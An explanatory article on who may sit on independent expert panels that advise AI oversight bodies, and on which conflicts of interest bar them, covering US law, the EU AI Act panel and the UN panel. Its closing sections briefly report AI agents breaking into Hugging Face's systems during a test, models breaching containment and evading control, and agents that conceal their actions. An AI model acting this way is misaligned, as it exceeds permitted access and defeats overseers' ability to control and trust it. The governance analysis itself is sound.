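# Independent technical panels for government oversight of advanced AI: who may sit on them and what conflicts of interest are barred

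## What a technical panel does and how independence rules work

An independent technical panel is a standing body of outside experts, created by law, that advises a public office on questions its own staff cannot settle but has no power to decide them. Legislatures have long attached such panels to programmes on drugs and nuclear waste, and the European Union's AI Act provides for one on general-purpose AI. A newer idea is to have a panel advise a public auditor, who would examine the risks of advanced AI for the legislature. In the US federal government, that auditor is the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Many of the people who understand the most capable AI models have worked for or taken money from the companies that train them (frontier developers), so a law that creates a panel has to specify which ties disqualify someone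 from serving.

### Auditor, evaluator and panel

GAO already audits AI, but most of this work requires little judgement about the models themselves. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff read five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, interviewed officials, and counted 94 government-wide AI requirements. Under auditing standards, they must collect "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings, and someone who reads statutes carefully can do that when the finding is a count of legal requirements.

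The risks of a frontier model are harder to audit. Suppose a developer reports that its newest model failed a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and copied the score correctly, but will find it much harder to tell whether the test was demanding enough or whether the company tried seriously to draw out the model's full ability. Researchers still argue about such questions, and a person outside the field will struggle to tell a sound answer from a merely confident one. In June 2021 GAO published a framework of questions for auditors of AI systems, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring, but someone still has to judge the answers.

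An audit office should probably hire some technical specialists, but a handful of salaried staff will not cover machine learning, computer security and biology in depth. Many leading researchers will not leave their laboratories for a government post, though they may well agree to serve on a panel for ten days a year.

Auditors, evaluators and panel members have separate jobs. The auditor gathers evidence, reports to the legislature and recommends changes, usually without power to compel anyone to make them. In December 2023, for example, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. Evaluators, who may work for a government institute, a nonprofit or a private firm, run models on set tasks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and write up the measurements. This work takes computing power and privileged access. Panel members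 read what the auditor and evaluators have produced, tell the auditor whether the methods support the conclusions, and suggest what to examine next, but they do not gather evidence or test models themselves.

Conflicts of interest work differently for evaluators and panel members. An evaluator that hopes for another contract from a developer might score it too generously. A panel member doesn't set the score but can argue that a weak test is good enough or that a line of inquiry isn't worth the auditor's time, and this influence is harder for outsiders to spot. Someone who holds both roles ends up reviewing their own work.

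### The parts of a panel statute

The obvious American template is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the general law on outside committees that advise the federal government. It is now chapter 10 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). It is doubtful whether the Act would cover a panel alongside the Comptroller General, but its checklist for drafters is still useful. A bill that creates an advisory committee should define the committee's purpose, balance its membership, protect its independent judgement, provide for its funding, reports and duration, and give it staff. The Act also identifies two sources of improper influence, the "appointing authority" and "any special interest". Conflict-of-interest rules deal only with special interests, so other parts of the panel's statute have to protect it against the appointing authority.

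The first of those parts is who appoints the members. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that the Act leaves the method of appointment open and that, by default, the head of the agency selects the members. Congress often gives the power to someone else. For example, the President appoints the board on toxic substances and worker health, but must first consult organisations with expertise in workers' health. For an auditor's panel, the auditor or legislative leaders could appoint the members, and either could be required to choose from a scientific body's shortlist. Letting the auditor choose keeps party leaders out of the selection, but it also allows the auditor to pick experts who already agree with the office.

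A panel can lose most of its knowledge at once if its members' terms are not staggered. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President under a 2020 law, listed 25 members whose terms began in April 2022. Two left early, and the other 23 terms all ended in April 2025, when only four later appointees on the list had time left to serve. The panel itself can also expire. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee ends after two years unless the President or the responsible officer renews it or Congress sets a different duration by law.

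The statute also sets out what expertise panel members must have. A broad phrase such as "AI-relevant expertise" lets the appointing authority choose almost anyone it likes. Assigning seats by field (for example, two for machine learning and one each for computer security, biosecurity and audit) leaves less room for favouritism. But the narrower the field, the more likely it is that its few specialists have all worked for a developer.

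The Federal Advisory Committee Act has no rule on removing members, and when a statute has no such rule, whoever appoints a member can usually dismiss them. A clause that limits removal to stated causes, such as neglect of duty or a false declaration, lets members give unwelcome advice without losing their seats. Those causes need to include a conflict of interest that arises after appointment, or the auditor may be unable to remove a member who has since taken a developer's money.

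An AI panel probably differs most from an ordinary committee in its access to confidential material. Members may need unpublished test results or details of how a company guards its models against theft. The statute has to authorise the auditor to share this material, bind members to secrecy and set a penalty for leaks. Access also creates a conflict of interest, since a member who consults for one developer would be reading a competitor's secrets.

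The Act's guidelines cap members' pay at the top rate for senior-level federal posts and allow travel expenses. An unpaid panel saves little money and favours people whose employers will subsidise their time, and in this field the employer may be a developer. Having its own staff matters as much as pay, because a panel without them sees only the papers that the auditor's staff choose to prepare.

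Committees under the Act meet in public after advance notice, keep detailed minutes and open their papers to inspection, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. The responsible official can close a session but must give written reasons. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to tell Congress how the government will act on it or why it won't. A similar duty on the Comptroller General would make it awkward to ignore a panel's advice.

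### The independence tools

An eligibility bar keeps anyone with a specified tie off the panel. President Obama imposed one in June 2010, when he directed departments to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees. Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to weigh individual cases, but its reach depends on how the drafter defines the tie. The 2010 rule excluded a company's registered lobbyist but not the vice-president who gave the lobbyist instructions.

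To cover past ties, drafters often add a look-back period, which bars anyone who had a disqualifying tie within a set number of years before appointment. Under a three-year look-back, a researcher who left a developer last spring cannot serve, but one who left four years ago can, even if she still owns a large block of the company's shares. Barring her would require a separate rule on share ownership in the statute.

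A funding bar excludes not only a developer's employees but also people who receive its money or other support, including grants, fees and computing credits (free time on a company's machines). It is the rule that affects universities. It would exclude a professor whose students train models on a developer's donated credits, but not a colleague whose institute is funded by a foundation the developer's founder set up, unless the wording covers indirect support. Wording that covers indirect support may exclude whole departments.

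In a declaration of interests, a panel member lists jobs, money, shares and other ties. The declaration itself does not exclude anyone, because someone else decides whether those ties matter. Declarations bring out facts that a search of public records would miss, such as a spouse's stock options, but they go out of date quickly. If a member files an accurate declaration in January and starts talking to a developer about a job in March, the form no longer describes her position. A good rule therefore requires updates within days of a change, rather than once a year.

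Recusal means that a member withdraws from one matter and stays on the panel for the rest. It suits work that divides into separate cases. If the auditor wants advice on one company's safety tests, a member who owns shares in that company can withdraw from that discussion. But if the question is what tests all developers should run, the same member has a stake in the answer, and there is no single company's case to withdraw from. A panel on frontier AI would face such general questions much of the time, so recusal is likely to be less useful there than on a body that reviews one product at a time.

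A waiver is official permission to take part despite a known conflict, though it does not remove the conflict. Waivers are meant for specialists who cannot be replaced. For example, the only available expert on a method of protecting models from theft might have a husband who works for a developer. If the same official recruits members and grants waivers, permission can become routine. The usual check is to publish each waiver with the reasons for it.

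A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after leaving the panel reduces a member's temptation to soften advice in the hope of a job. It would not, however, stop a former member from advising an investment fund that owns part of the developer. The ban most affects younger researchers, who have long careers ahead of them and may decline a seat as a result.

Researchers have studied how much these ties change members' advice on drug advisory committees. The choice between tools depends on the size of that effect, because eligibility, look-back and funding rules can exclude people whose judgement is sound, while declarations, recusal and waivers can leave biased members on the panel.

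### What federal law supplies by default

US federal law regulates an advisory committee as a whole through the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its individual members through a criminal statute.

The central rule for a committee is that its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. A balanced committee is not necessarily independent, because it can satisfy the rule by seating interested parties on several sides. The Act's general provisions list no disqualifying ties and leave it to each committee's founding law to include "appropriate provisions" against special interests. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 58% of which existed because a statute required them.

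Twelve of the 25 members originally listed for the National AI Advisory Committee held posts at technology companies. They included a co-founder of Anthropic, a senior vice president of Google who served as vice chair, and executives from Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the six members of its working group on AI futures and preparedness came from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. This mix may be reasonable for a body that advises on national competitiveness and the workforce, among other things, but it would be strange for a panel that helps an auditor examine those same companies.

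The rule for individuals is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An official commits an offence if he participates "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as participation. An interest also counts if it belongs to his spouse, minor child, or general partner, an organisation where he works or sits on the board, or anyone with whom he is negotiating for a job. A professor who owns shares in a developer could not advise a department on a contract with that developer.

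The appointing official can waive this restriction in two ways. The official may find, in writing and in advance, that the interest is too small to affect the member's integrity. For advisory committees, the official has an easier option, which is to review the member's financial disclosure report and certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of either determination, though the agency can withhold some details.

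Section 208 has wide gaps compared with the tools above. It sets no look-back period, so a former employer does not count once the member has no financial ties to it. It covers a research grant only to the extent that the member or his university stands to gain or lose from the matter. It also applies to a "particular matter" and requires, according to the government's plain-language summary *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a "close causal link" between the matter and the financial interest, so a panel's general report on AI risk could easily fall outside the section.

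Most outside experts come under section 208 as special government employees. Section 202 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines these as officers or employees who perform temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Some conflict rules are looser for them. Section 209, for example, bars outside parties from supplementing an official's government salary but exempts special government employees, so a developer could keep paying an employee who served on a committee in that status without breaking the rule. Some committees also have members whom the government classes as representatives, who speak for an industry or another group. Section 208 does not apply to them because they are not government employees.

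### Whether these rules reach the Comptroller General's panel

The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably does not apply to such a panel, although its wording is ambiguous. Its definition includes a committee that Congress establishes by statute to advise "one or more agencies or officers of the Federal Government", and the Comptroller General is, in ordinary English, an officer of the federal government. But the rest of the Act suggests that it is meant for executive-branch committees. Its findings concern committees that advise "the executive branch", and it mentions the Comptroller General as the person who may audit committees' financial records. The government-wide regulation under the Act is headed *What Policies Apply to Advisory Committees Established Within the Executive Branch?* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Advisory Committees*,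 takes the same view of the Act's purpose, but adds that Congress can choose to apply the Act to a legislative-branch committee and that existing statutes are sometimes unclear about whether Congress has done so.

Section 208 covers officers and employees of the executive branch "or of any independent agency of the United States", and lawyers have disagreed for decades over whether that includes GAO. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered a related question, whether section 207 on employment after government service applied to GAO, in *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 207 to the General Accounting Office* (1979) (GAO's name until 2004). The office accepted that sections 207, 208 and 209 did not then reach the legislative branch, but concluded that section 207 did apply to GAO. It reasoned in part that the statutes also mentioned independent agencies, so there was no need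 to assign GAO to one of the three branches. The Office of Government Ethics reached a similar result that year on the ground that title 5 counts GAO among the "executive agencies".

In 1989 Congress added definitions to section 202, which now name GAO as a legislative-branch body. That supplies much of what the 1979 lawyers found missing. But the same definitions place every title 5 "executive agency" in the executive branch, which on the 1979 reading includes GAO, and section 208 still contains the words about independent agencies. The express mention of GAO seems the stronger evidence, and other provisions are consistent with it. The U.S. Code's *Ethics in Government Act of 1978* (2010) put GAO in the legislative branch for financial disclosure, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for federal conduct rules leave out both GAO and special government employees of the legislative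 branch. Courts also tend to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor would have a weak case against a panel member.

Because section 202 extends special government employee status to the legislative branch, an expert on the Comptroller General's panel could probably hold that status without being subject to section 208. Section 203 would apply, at least in part. It bars officials in all three branches from taking pay for representing someone before a federal agency in a matter where the government has a stake, though the ban is narrower for special government employees. It would not stop a member from holding a developer's shares while advising the auditor on that developer.

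If a court did decide that section 208 applied, a panel outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act could not use the easier waiver, which is open only to members of committees under that Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* repeats this condition. The Comptroller General would then have to find that a valuable expert's shareholding was insubstantial, or do without the expert on that matter.

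GAO's internal rules could fill part of the gap. A GAO booklet for its own staff, apparently from 1986, made each employee fully responsible for notifying a supervisor of any relationship that might cause a conflict. The Comptroller General could ask panel members to accept similar terms, but the appointing authority could relax any rule it wrote, and breaking the rule would carry no criminal penalty. States that want a panel alongside their own auditor have even less existing law to draw on, since the Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts bodies that advise state officials and section 208 does not cover state employees.

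The panel's own statute therefore has to set the rules. Congress could apply section 208 to members as if they worked in the executive branch, which would bring in its penalties but also its gaps on past employment and grants. Or it could write its own eligibility rules, look-back periods and funding bars, and name the official who may waive them. Either way, the bill should state which parts of the Federal Advisory Committee Act apply, because the Act's requirements for open meetings and public papers would be hard to reconcile with a panel that reads developers' secrets.

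## The expert panels of the European Union and the United Nations

The European Union has written independence rules for an AI panel, and sixty experts have served under them since June 2026. *Article 68* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides for the panel (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Its members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can open an investigation based on what the panel tells it, whereas GAO can usually only recommend changes, so a biased expert could do more damage on this panel than on one advising GAO.

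Article 68 lets the Commission choose the members, who must have expertise in AI, an ability to work diligently and objectively, and "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The Act leaves the details to a subordinate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

### Seats, quotas and selection

The panel can have up to 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, must have one to three members on the panel, as long as a suitable person applies and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Between two equally qualified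 candidates, the Commission prefers the one whose gender is underrepresented.

In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, attributed the quotas to pressure from member states, whose approval the regulation needed. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. Quotas also make a conflict rule harder to apply. If a small country has three people who understand how to test advanced models and two of them consult for a developer, only one candidate is left. The Commission can use the exception for countries without a suitable applicant, but only if it is willing to leave a member state without a seat.

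The fields of expertise appear in the recruitment notice, the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). There are eight:

- evaluation of what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards and developers' risk management
- misuse and other risks to society, including chemical and biological weapons
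- AI-assisted hacking
- developers' own security against theft and leaks
- dangers that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception and self-replication
- measurement of the computing power used in training

A candidate needs proven expertise in only one of these fields, together with a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of scientific impact. No field has reserved seats. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) for the regulation itself to list technical fields and require proportionate representation of each. The Commission put the list in the call instead, so it can revise the fields every two years without changing the law. That suits a fast-moving subject, but it also gives the Commission more freedom in choosing members.

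The call opened on 16 June 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and closed on 14 September. Candidates sent a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. The AI Office told them it would also search public information, such as their publications, for possible conflicts. Qualified candidates who are not selected go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace a member it dismisses. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, but the Commission appoints them.

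### Alerts and information requests

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, two months after the Commission appointed the members.

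An alert does not bind the AI Office, which has two weeks to process it. The office can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, take other enforcement measures, or close the alert without acting. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as a possible trigger for investigations.

The panel needs a simple majority of its members to issue an alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The Commission's draft had required a larger, qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute objected that this threshold was too high for a warning that does not automatically change a model's legal status, and the final regulation has the lower one.

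Under the regulation's wording, a member who withdraws from a vote has the same effect as one who votes against, because the majority is counted from all members of the panel, not just those who vote. Suppose ten members have ties to a developer and properly step aside when the panel considers an alert about its model. Supporters still need 31 votes, now from 50 people, so each recusal makes an alert about that developer harder to pass. The panel's rules of procedure may soften this effect, since they must cover voting and may allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects. A drafter could avoid the problem by requiring a majority of the members eligible to vote.

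Members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, makes the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60) must support it. That threshold is low enough that members with industry ties would find it hard to block a request by themselves. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request is no wider than necessary. The AI Office then decides within two weeks whether to grant the request, taking the company's trade secrets into account. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may see the documents, for a limited time and after the rapporteur has promised in writing to use them only for that task.

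Very small groups do much of the panel's work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. The rapporteur decides which questions to pursue, reads the confidential papers and writes the first draft, so a biased rapporteur has more influence than a biased member casting one of sixty votes on an alert. Bias can favour a single company rather than the whole industry. A member who owns shares in one developer might play down a risk in its model, or be quick to see a risk in a competitor's.

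A panel member's conflict of interest could also lead a court to overturn the AI Office's decisions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, warned the Commission of this risk in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that if the panel was not objectively impartial, AI companies would challenge decisions based on its advice and win, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. The Commission therefore has its own reason to be strict about conflicts, since developers' lawyers will read the members' declarations carefully.

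### What Article 10 bars

Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation sets a test for the independence that the Act requires in general terms. Throughout the term of office, an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", and the sentence ends with "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The grammar of those last words allows two readings. They may explain the ban, in which case every job or contract with a provider disqualifies an expert. Or they may limit the ban to jobs and contracts that could affect the expert's judgement, in which case the Commission could decide that a particular contract is harmless.

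The ban needs some limit. Anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider, and the drafters cannot have meant to exclude them. The Act also defines a provider broadly, as any person or public body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that builds a chatbot for its students might therefore count as a provider, and all its professors would be employees of one. The narrower reading of the ban avoids these results, but it could also permit a modest consultancy contract with a frontier developer, which is surely one of the ties the rule is meant to prevent. The drafters could have explicitly exempted ordinary purchases and public employers, and banned paid work for AI companies outright.

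The European Commission's call for experts states the rule without a qualifier. A candidate must not be an employee of a provider or have a contract with one, either when applying or at any time during the term. This wording is clearer than the regulation's and applies from slightly earlier, but the call is a recruitment notice, and the regulation outranks it. A member who faced dismissal over a small contract would therefore cite the regulation.

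Neither version contains a look-back period or a waiting period after service. A researcher who resigned from a developer on 1 September 2025 could have applied to the panel the following week, and a member can leave the panel and join a company it has just examined.

Article 10 probably does not cover research grants or shares either. When a company funds a laboratory, its contract is usually with the university, not with the professor who runs the laboratory. The bar may apply if the professor signs the grant agreement personally, but eligibility would then depend more on who signs than on how much the laboratory needs the money. A shareholder is not an employee of the company, and people do not ordinarily describe owning shares as having a contract with it.

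The Act's broader wording could still cover these ties. Candidates must be able to demonstrate independence from any provider, and someone whose laboratory relies on a developer's computing credits, or who holds a million euros of its stock, would struggle to do so. But the Commission decides case by case whether a candidate meets this standard, and it may be lenient. The declaration form attached to the Commission's call, unlike the Act, explicitly names past jobs, grants and shares.

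| Tie to an AI provider | Does Article 10 bar it? | Must the member declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | Yes, subject to the qualifier | Yes |
| Current consultancy contract | Yes, subject to the qualifier | Yes |
| Job that ended before the application | No | Yes, if within the past five years |
| Grant, fellowship or computing credits for the member or their research institution | Usually not | Yes, if within the past five years |
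| Shares | Probably not | Yes, above €10,000 in one company or 5% of its votes |
| Spouse's, child's or parent's interests | No | Yes, if they could seem to undermine the member's independence |
| Agreed future job | Not until it starts or the member signs a contract | Yes, as an upcoming activity |

### Declarations, recusal and removal

The form is much more thorough than the eligibility rule. It also covers unpaid posts, seats on scientific advisory boards, patents, expert testimony and positions in which the person defended an opinion on AI. Members have to update it whenever their circumstances change. But someone with €9,000 of shares in each of four developers would not have to list them under financial interests, though a final catch-all question might prompt her to disclose them. A live-in partner does not count as a spouse unless the couple is married or has registered the relationship.

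A declared interest does not automatically exclude a candidate. Commission officials review the form and decide whether the interest could compromise the candidate's independence or reasonably appear to. If they find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or make it with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, taking no part in drafting an opinion, or abstaining from discussing and voting on particular items. Officials choose between exclusion and recusal without a fixed rule about which ties call for which.

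After members are appointed, the panel's secretariat takes over identifying conflicts of interest. It consists of staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Commission must also consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it can keep a member with ties to a company from working on that company's case.

The regulation has a separate rule for panel members who become evaluators. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, including panel members, to test a model on its behalf. Before appointing a member, the Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect the member's independence in any panel task already under way and, if so, give that task to someone else. This is a sensible way to keep experts from reviewing their own work, but it covers only tasks the member already has. It would not stop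 a member who has tested a model from later taking on a panel opinion about the same model, so the general rule on task assignment would have to prevent that conflict.

The Commission must publish each member's name, CV and declaration "without undue delay". Outsiders can therefore check a declaration against what they know, although the Commission also promises to ask search engines not to show the forms in their results. The list of required publications does not include officials' decisions about conflicts. If the Commission bars a member from three agenda items because of a shareholding, the public may see the shareholding on her form but not the restriction or the reasons for it. US law is more open here, since anyone can request a copy of the waiver that allows an official with a conflict to take part.

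The Commission may, but need not, dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality. The call also allows dismissal on the looser ground that a member can no longer contribute effectively. The regulation gives a member who disagrees no hearing or appeal within the panel's own procedures. The panel's independence from the Commission is also a concern. The Commission selects members, assigns their tasks, judges their conflicts and decides whether to renew them after two years. It pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who spend a month on an alert that the office would rather not receive do that work unpaid. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but an expert who hopes for a second term may still avoid displeasing the Commission.

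### The stricter rule that the Commission dropped

The Commission's 2024 draft was stricter on conflicts of interest than the final regulation. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes its rule that "Experts shall not have financial or other interests in a provider of AI systems". The draft also listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria. Both phrases are missing from the final regulation. The journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (2025) that the Commission had made significant changes on conflicts of interest. The regulation's recitals do not explain the changes.

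ICCL had pressed for the opposite change, asking the Commission to make any conflict in a candidate's declaration a reason for ineligibility. It noted that the draft included both a promise that members would have no conflicts and an instruction that officials consider members' conflicts when assigning tasks. The Commission instead dropped the promise, which removed most of the inconsistency.

It did accept some other criticisms. ICCL wanted deadlines for the AI Office to answer the panel, and the final text sets them at two weeks. ICCL also wanted the office to publish its decisions on requests for information, with reasons, so that the public could see how often it refused the panel, but under the regulation the office reports those decisions only to the member states' board.

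A complete ban on financial interests, read strictly, would have excluded a lecturer whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares, and probably most people with savings in a stock-market fund. The Commission could have avoided this by barring only people with interests above €10,000, the threshold in its own declaration form. That rule would have been easy to write and check.

The drafting reflects a disagreement about whether conflicts of interest can be managed at all. The ICCL argued in its letter that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly, so officials could not hope to manage conflicts and had to eliminate them. It was confident that Europe had enough academics without conflicts, but suggested that, if this proved wrong, the Commission offer conflicted experts a place on the Advisory Forum, a separate body for wider interests.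 Zenner disagreed, writing that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He considered this acceptable as long as a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

Zenner's argument works reasonably well for an alert, which needs 31 people to agree, so a few biased votes will rarely decide the matter. It works badly for ordinary tasks done by a rapporteur and two contributors, because a balanced group of sixty can still produce an unbalanced group of three. One could accept his view about membership and still insist that rapporteurs have no ties to the companies their task concerns. The regulation permits but does not require the Commission to work this way.

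ICCL's suggestion about the forum also deserves more attention than it seems to have received. On the day it appointed the panel, the Commission also appointed an Advisory Forum with members from industry, academia and civil society (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Companies can share their knowledge with the AI Office through the forum, so the panel does not need conflicted members merely to hear what industry thinks. The panel may still need people who have worked inside a developer and know how such companies train and test their models, but this is a better argument for a short look-back period than for having no look-back period.

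### The sixty members and their first months

The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. More than 1,000 experts had applied, according to a spokesman for a Czech university with two successful candidates, quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. If so, about one applicant in seventeen got a seat, and the Commission had plenty of choice overall, though perhaps not in every country or speciality.

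According to the European Commission's list of members, all 27 EU countries have at least one national on the panel, as do Norway and Iceland, while Liechtenstein has none. These countries account for 49 of the 60 members, one more than the quota requires. The other 11 include two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one Chinese national.

Most members work at universities, and the rest work at organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. He is one of three current members of a Cambridge centre for the study of intelligence on the panel, which also includes two former members of the centre, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The nominee for vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, runs The Future Society,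 and another member, Adam Gleave, runs FAR AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*, a report on a September conference. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). The Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations of interest in a single file next to the list of members, so anyone can look up a member's ties.

Independent research organisations are a hard case for Article 10. Some test developers' models before release, which requires the developers' cooperation. One is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that METR had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and that the Commission had separately hired it and other specialists to help regulators notice when models evade human control. An employee of such an organisation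 normally has no personal contract with a developer, even if her employer does, so Article 10 would probably let her join the panel. She would have to declare her job and any support her institution receives from developers on the form, and Commission officials would then decide whether the tie matters. People who do this work have the skill the panel most needs. Zenner thought that an effective panel "necessarily requires independent third-party evaluators", and a rule that excluded everyone whose employer had ever worked with a developer would remove many of them.

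The panel's first big subject was incidents in which developers lose control of their models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about such incidents. It also discussed how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, took part.

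After that meeting, members helped write questions for the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. It heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions and discussed the scope of its early work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

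In these accounts the panel has contributed to requests that the AI Office was making anyway. The Commission has not described any qualified alert or any request that a third of the members had to authorise, so the panel may not yet have used its formal powers. But it does have informal influence, and the conflict rules matter just as much for that. A member with a large holding in Anthropic could have made a question to the company vaguer, or one to OpenAI sharper, without this showing up in any vote. The Commission did not say in its notice of the November meeting whether any member had stepped aside from this work.

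### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution. The UN took applications until the end of October 2025, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* by the German internet association eco. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and the member states appointed forty people, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's job is to set out where scientists agree and disagree about AI, and its reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of intergovernmental talks.

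It published a preliminary report by early July 2026. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with a detailed criticism of how the panel handles its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the report names the panel's funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. But it does not say how much each gave, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. Nor did they find any declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that none of this was evidence that industry or governments had captured the panel. (Dignum had earlier sat on the UN advisory body that recommended its creation, as the article discloses.)

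The UN panel is looser about disclosure than the European one. EU law requires every member's declaration to be public, whereas the UN had published none when Tucker and colleagues wrote. Members may well have declared their interests to the UN privately, but outsiders cannot check those declarations. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues recommended the most open of these models, together with a permanent conflict-of-interest committee and rules on recusal. The EU has recusal rules but leaves them to officials.

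The two panels also differ in who pays for them. The Commission pays its experts from its own budget, while the UN panel depends partly on donors with interests in the subject, including a fund whose wealth came from the technology industry. A rule against members taking money from interested parties would not cover these donations, because they go to the institution. Tucker and colleagues proposed that donors contribute to a common pool, so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

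The UN arrangement may protect members better in one respect, because the Secretary-General and the member states share the power to appoint them, whereas the Commission alone chooses the EU panel's members and can also dismiss them. But governments may favour candidates who will not embarrass them. Tucker and colleagues were as worried about independence from states as about independence from industry. They compared the UN panel with the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and said it was unclear whether states would have similar control over the AI panel's reports. They also wanted a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims.

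Some of the criticism from Tucker and colleagues concerns bias that no declaration of interests would reveal. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on developers' benchmark scores and similar evidence for its claims about what AI can do. It also gives much more room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which they said matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. An expert with no shares or industry funding can still steer a panel toward her own research subject. The usual remedy is a mixed membership and a published account of how the panel chose its topics, and Tucker and colleagues asked for the published account. Not everyone will share their priorities, especially after the events of that summer.

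In September the UN panel presented another report, on AI agents and loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It examined the Hugging Face break-in and argued that eventually stopping the attack did not prove that people could reliably control such agents. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

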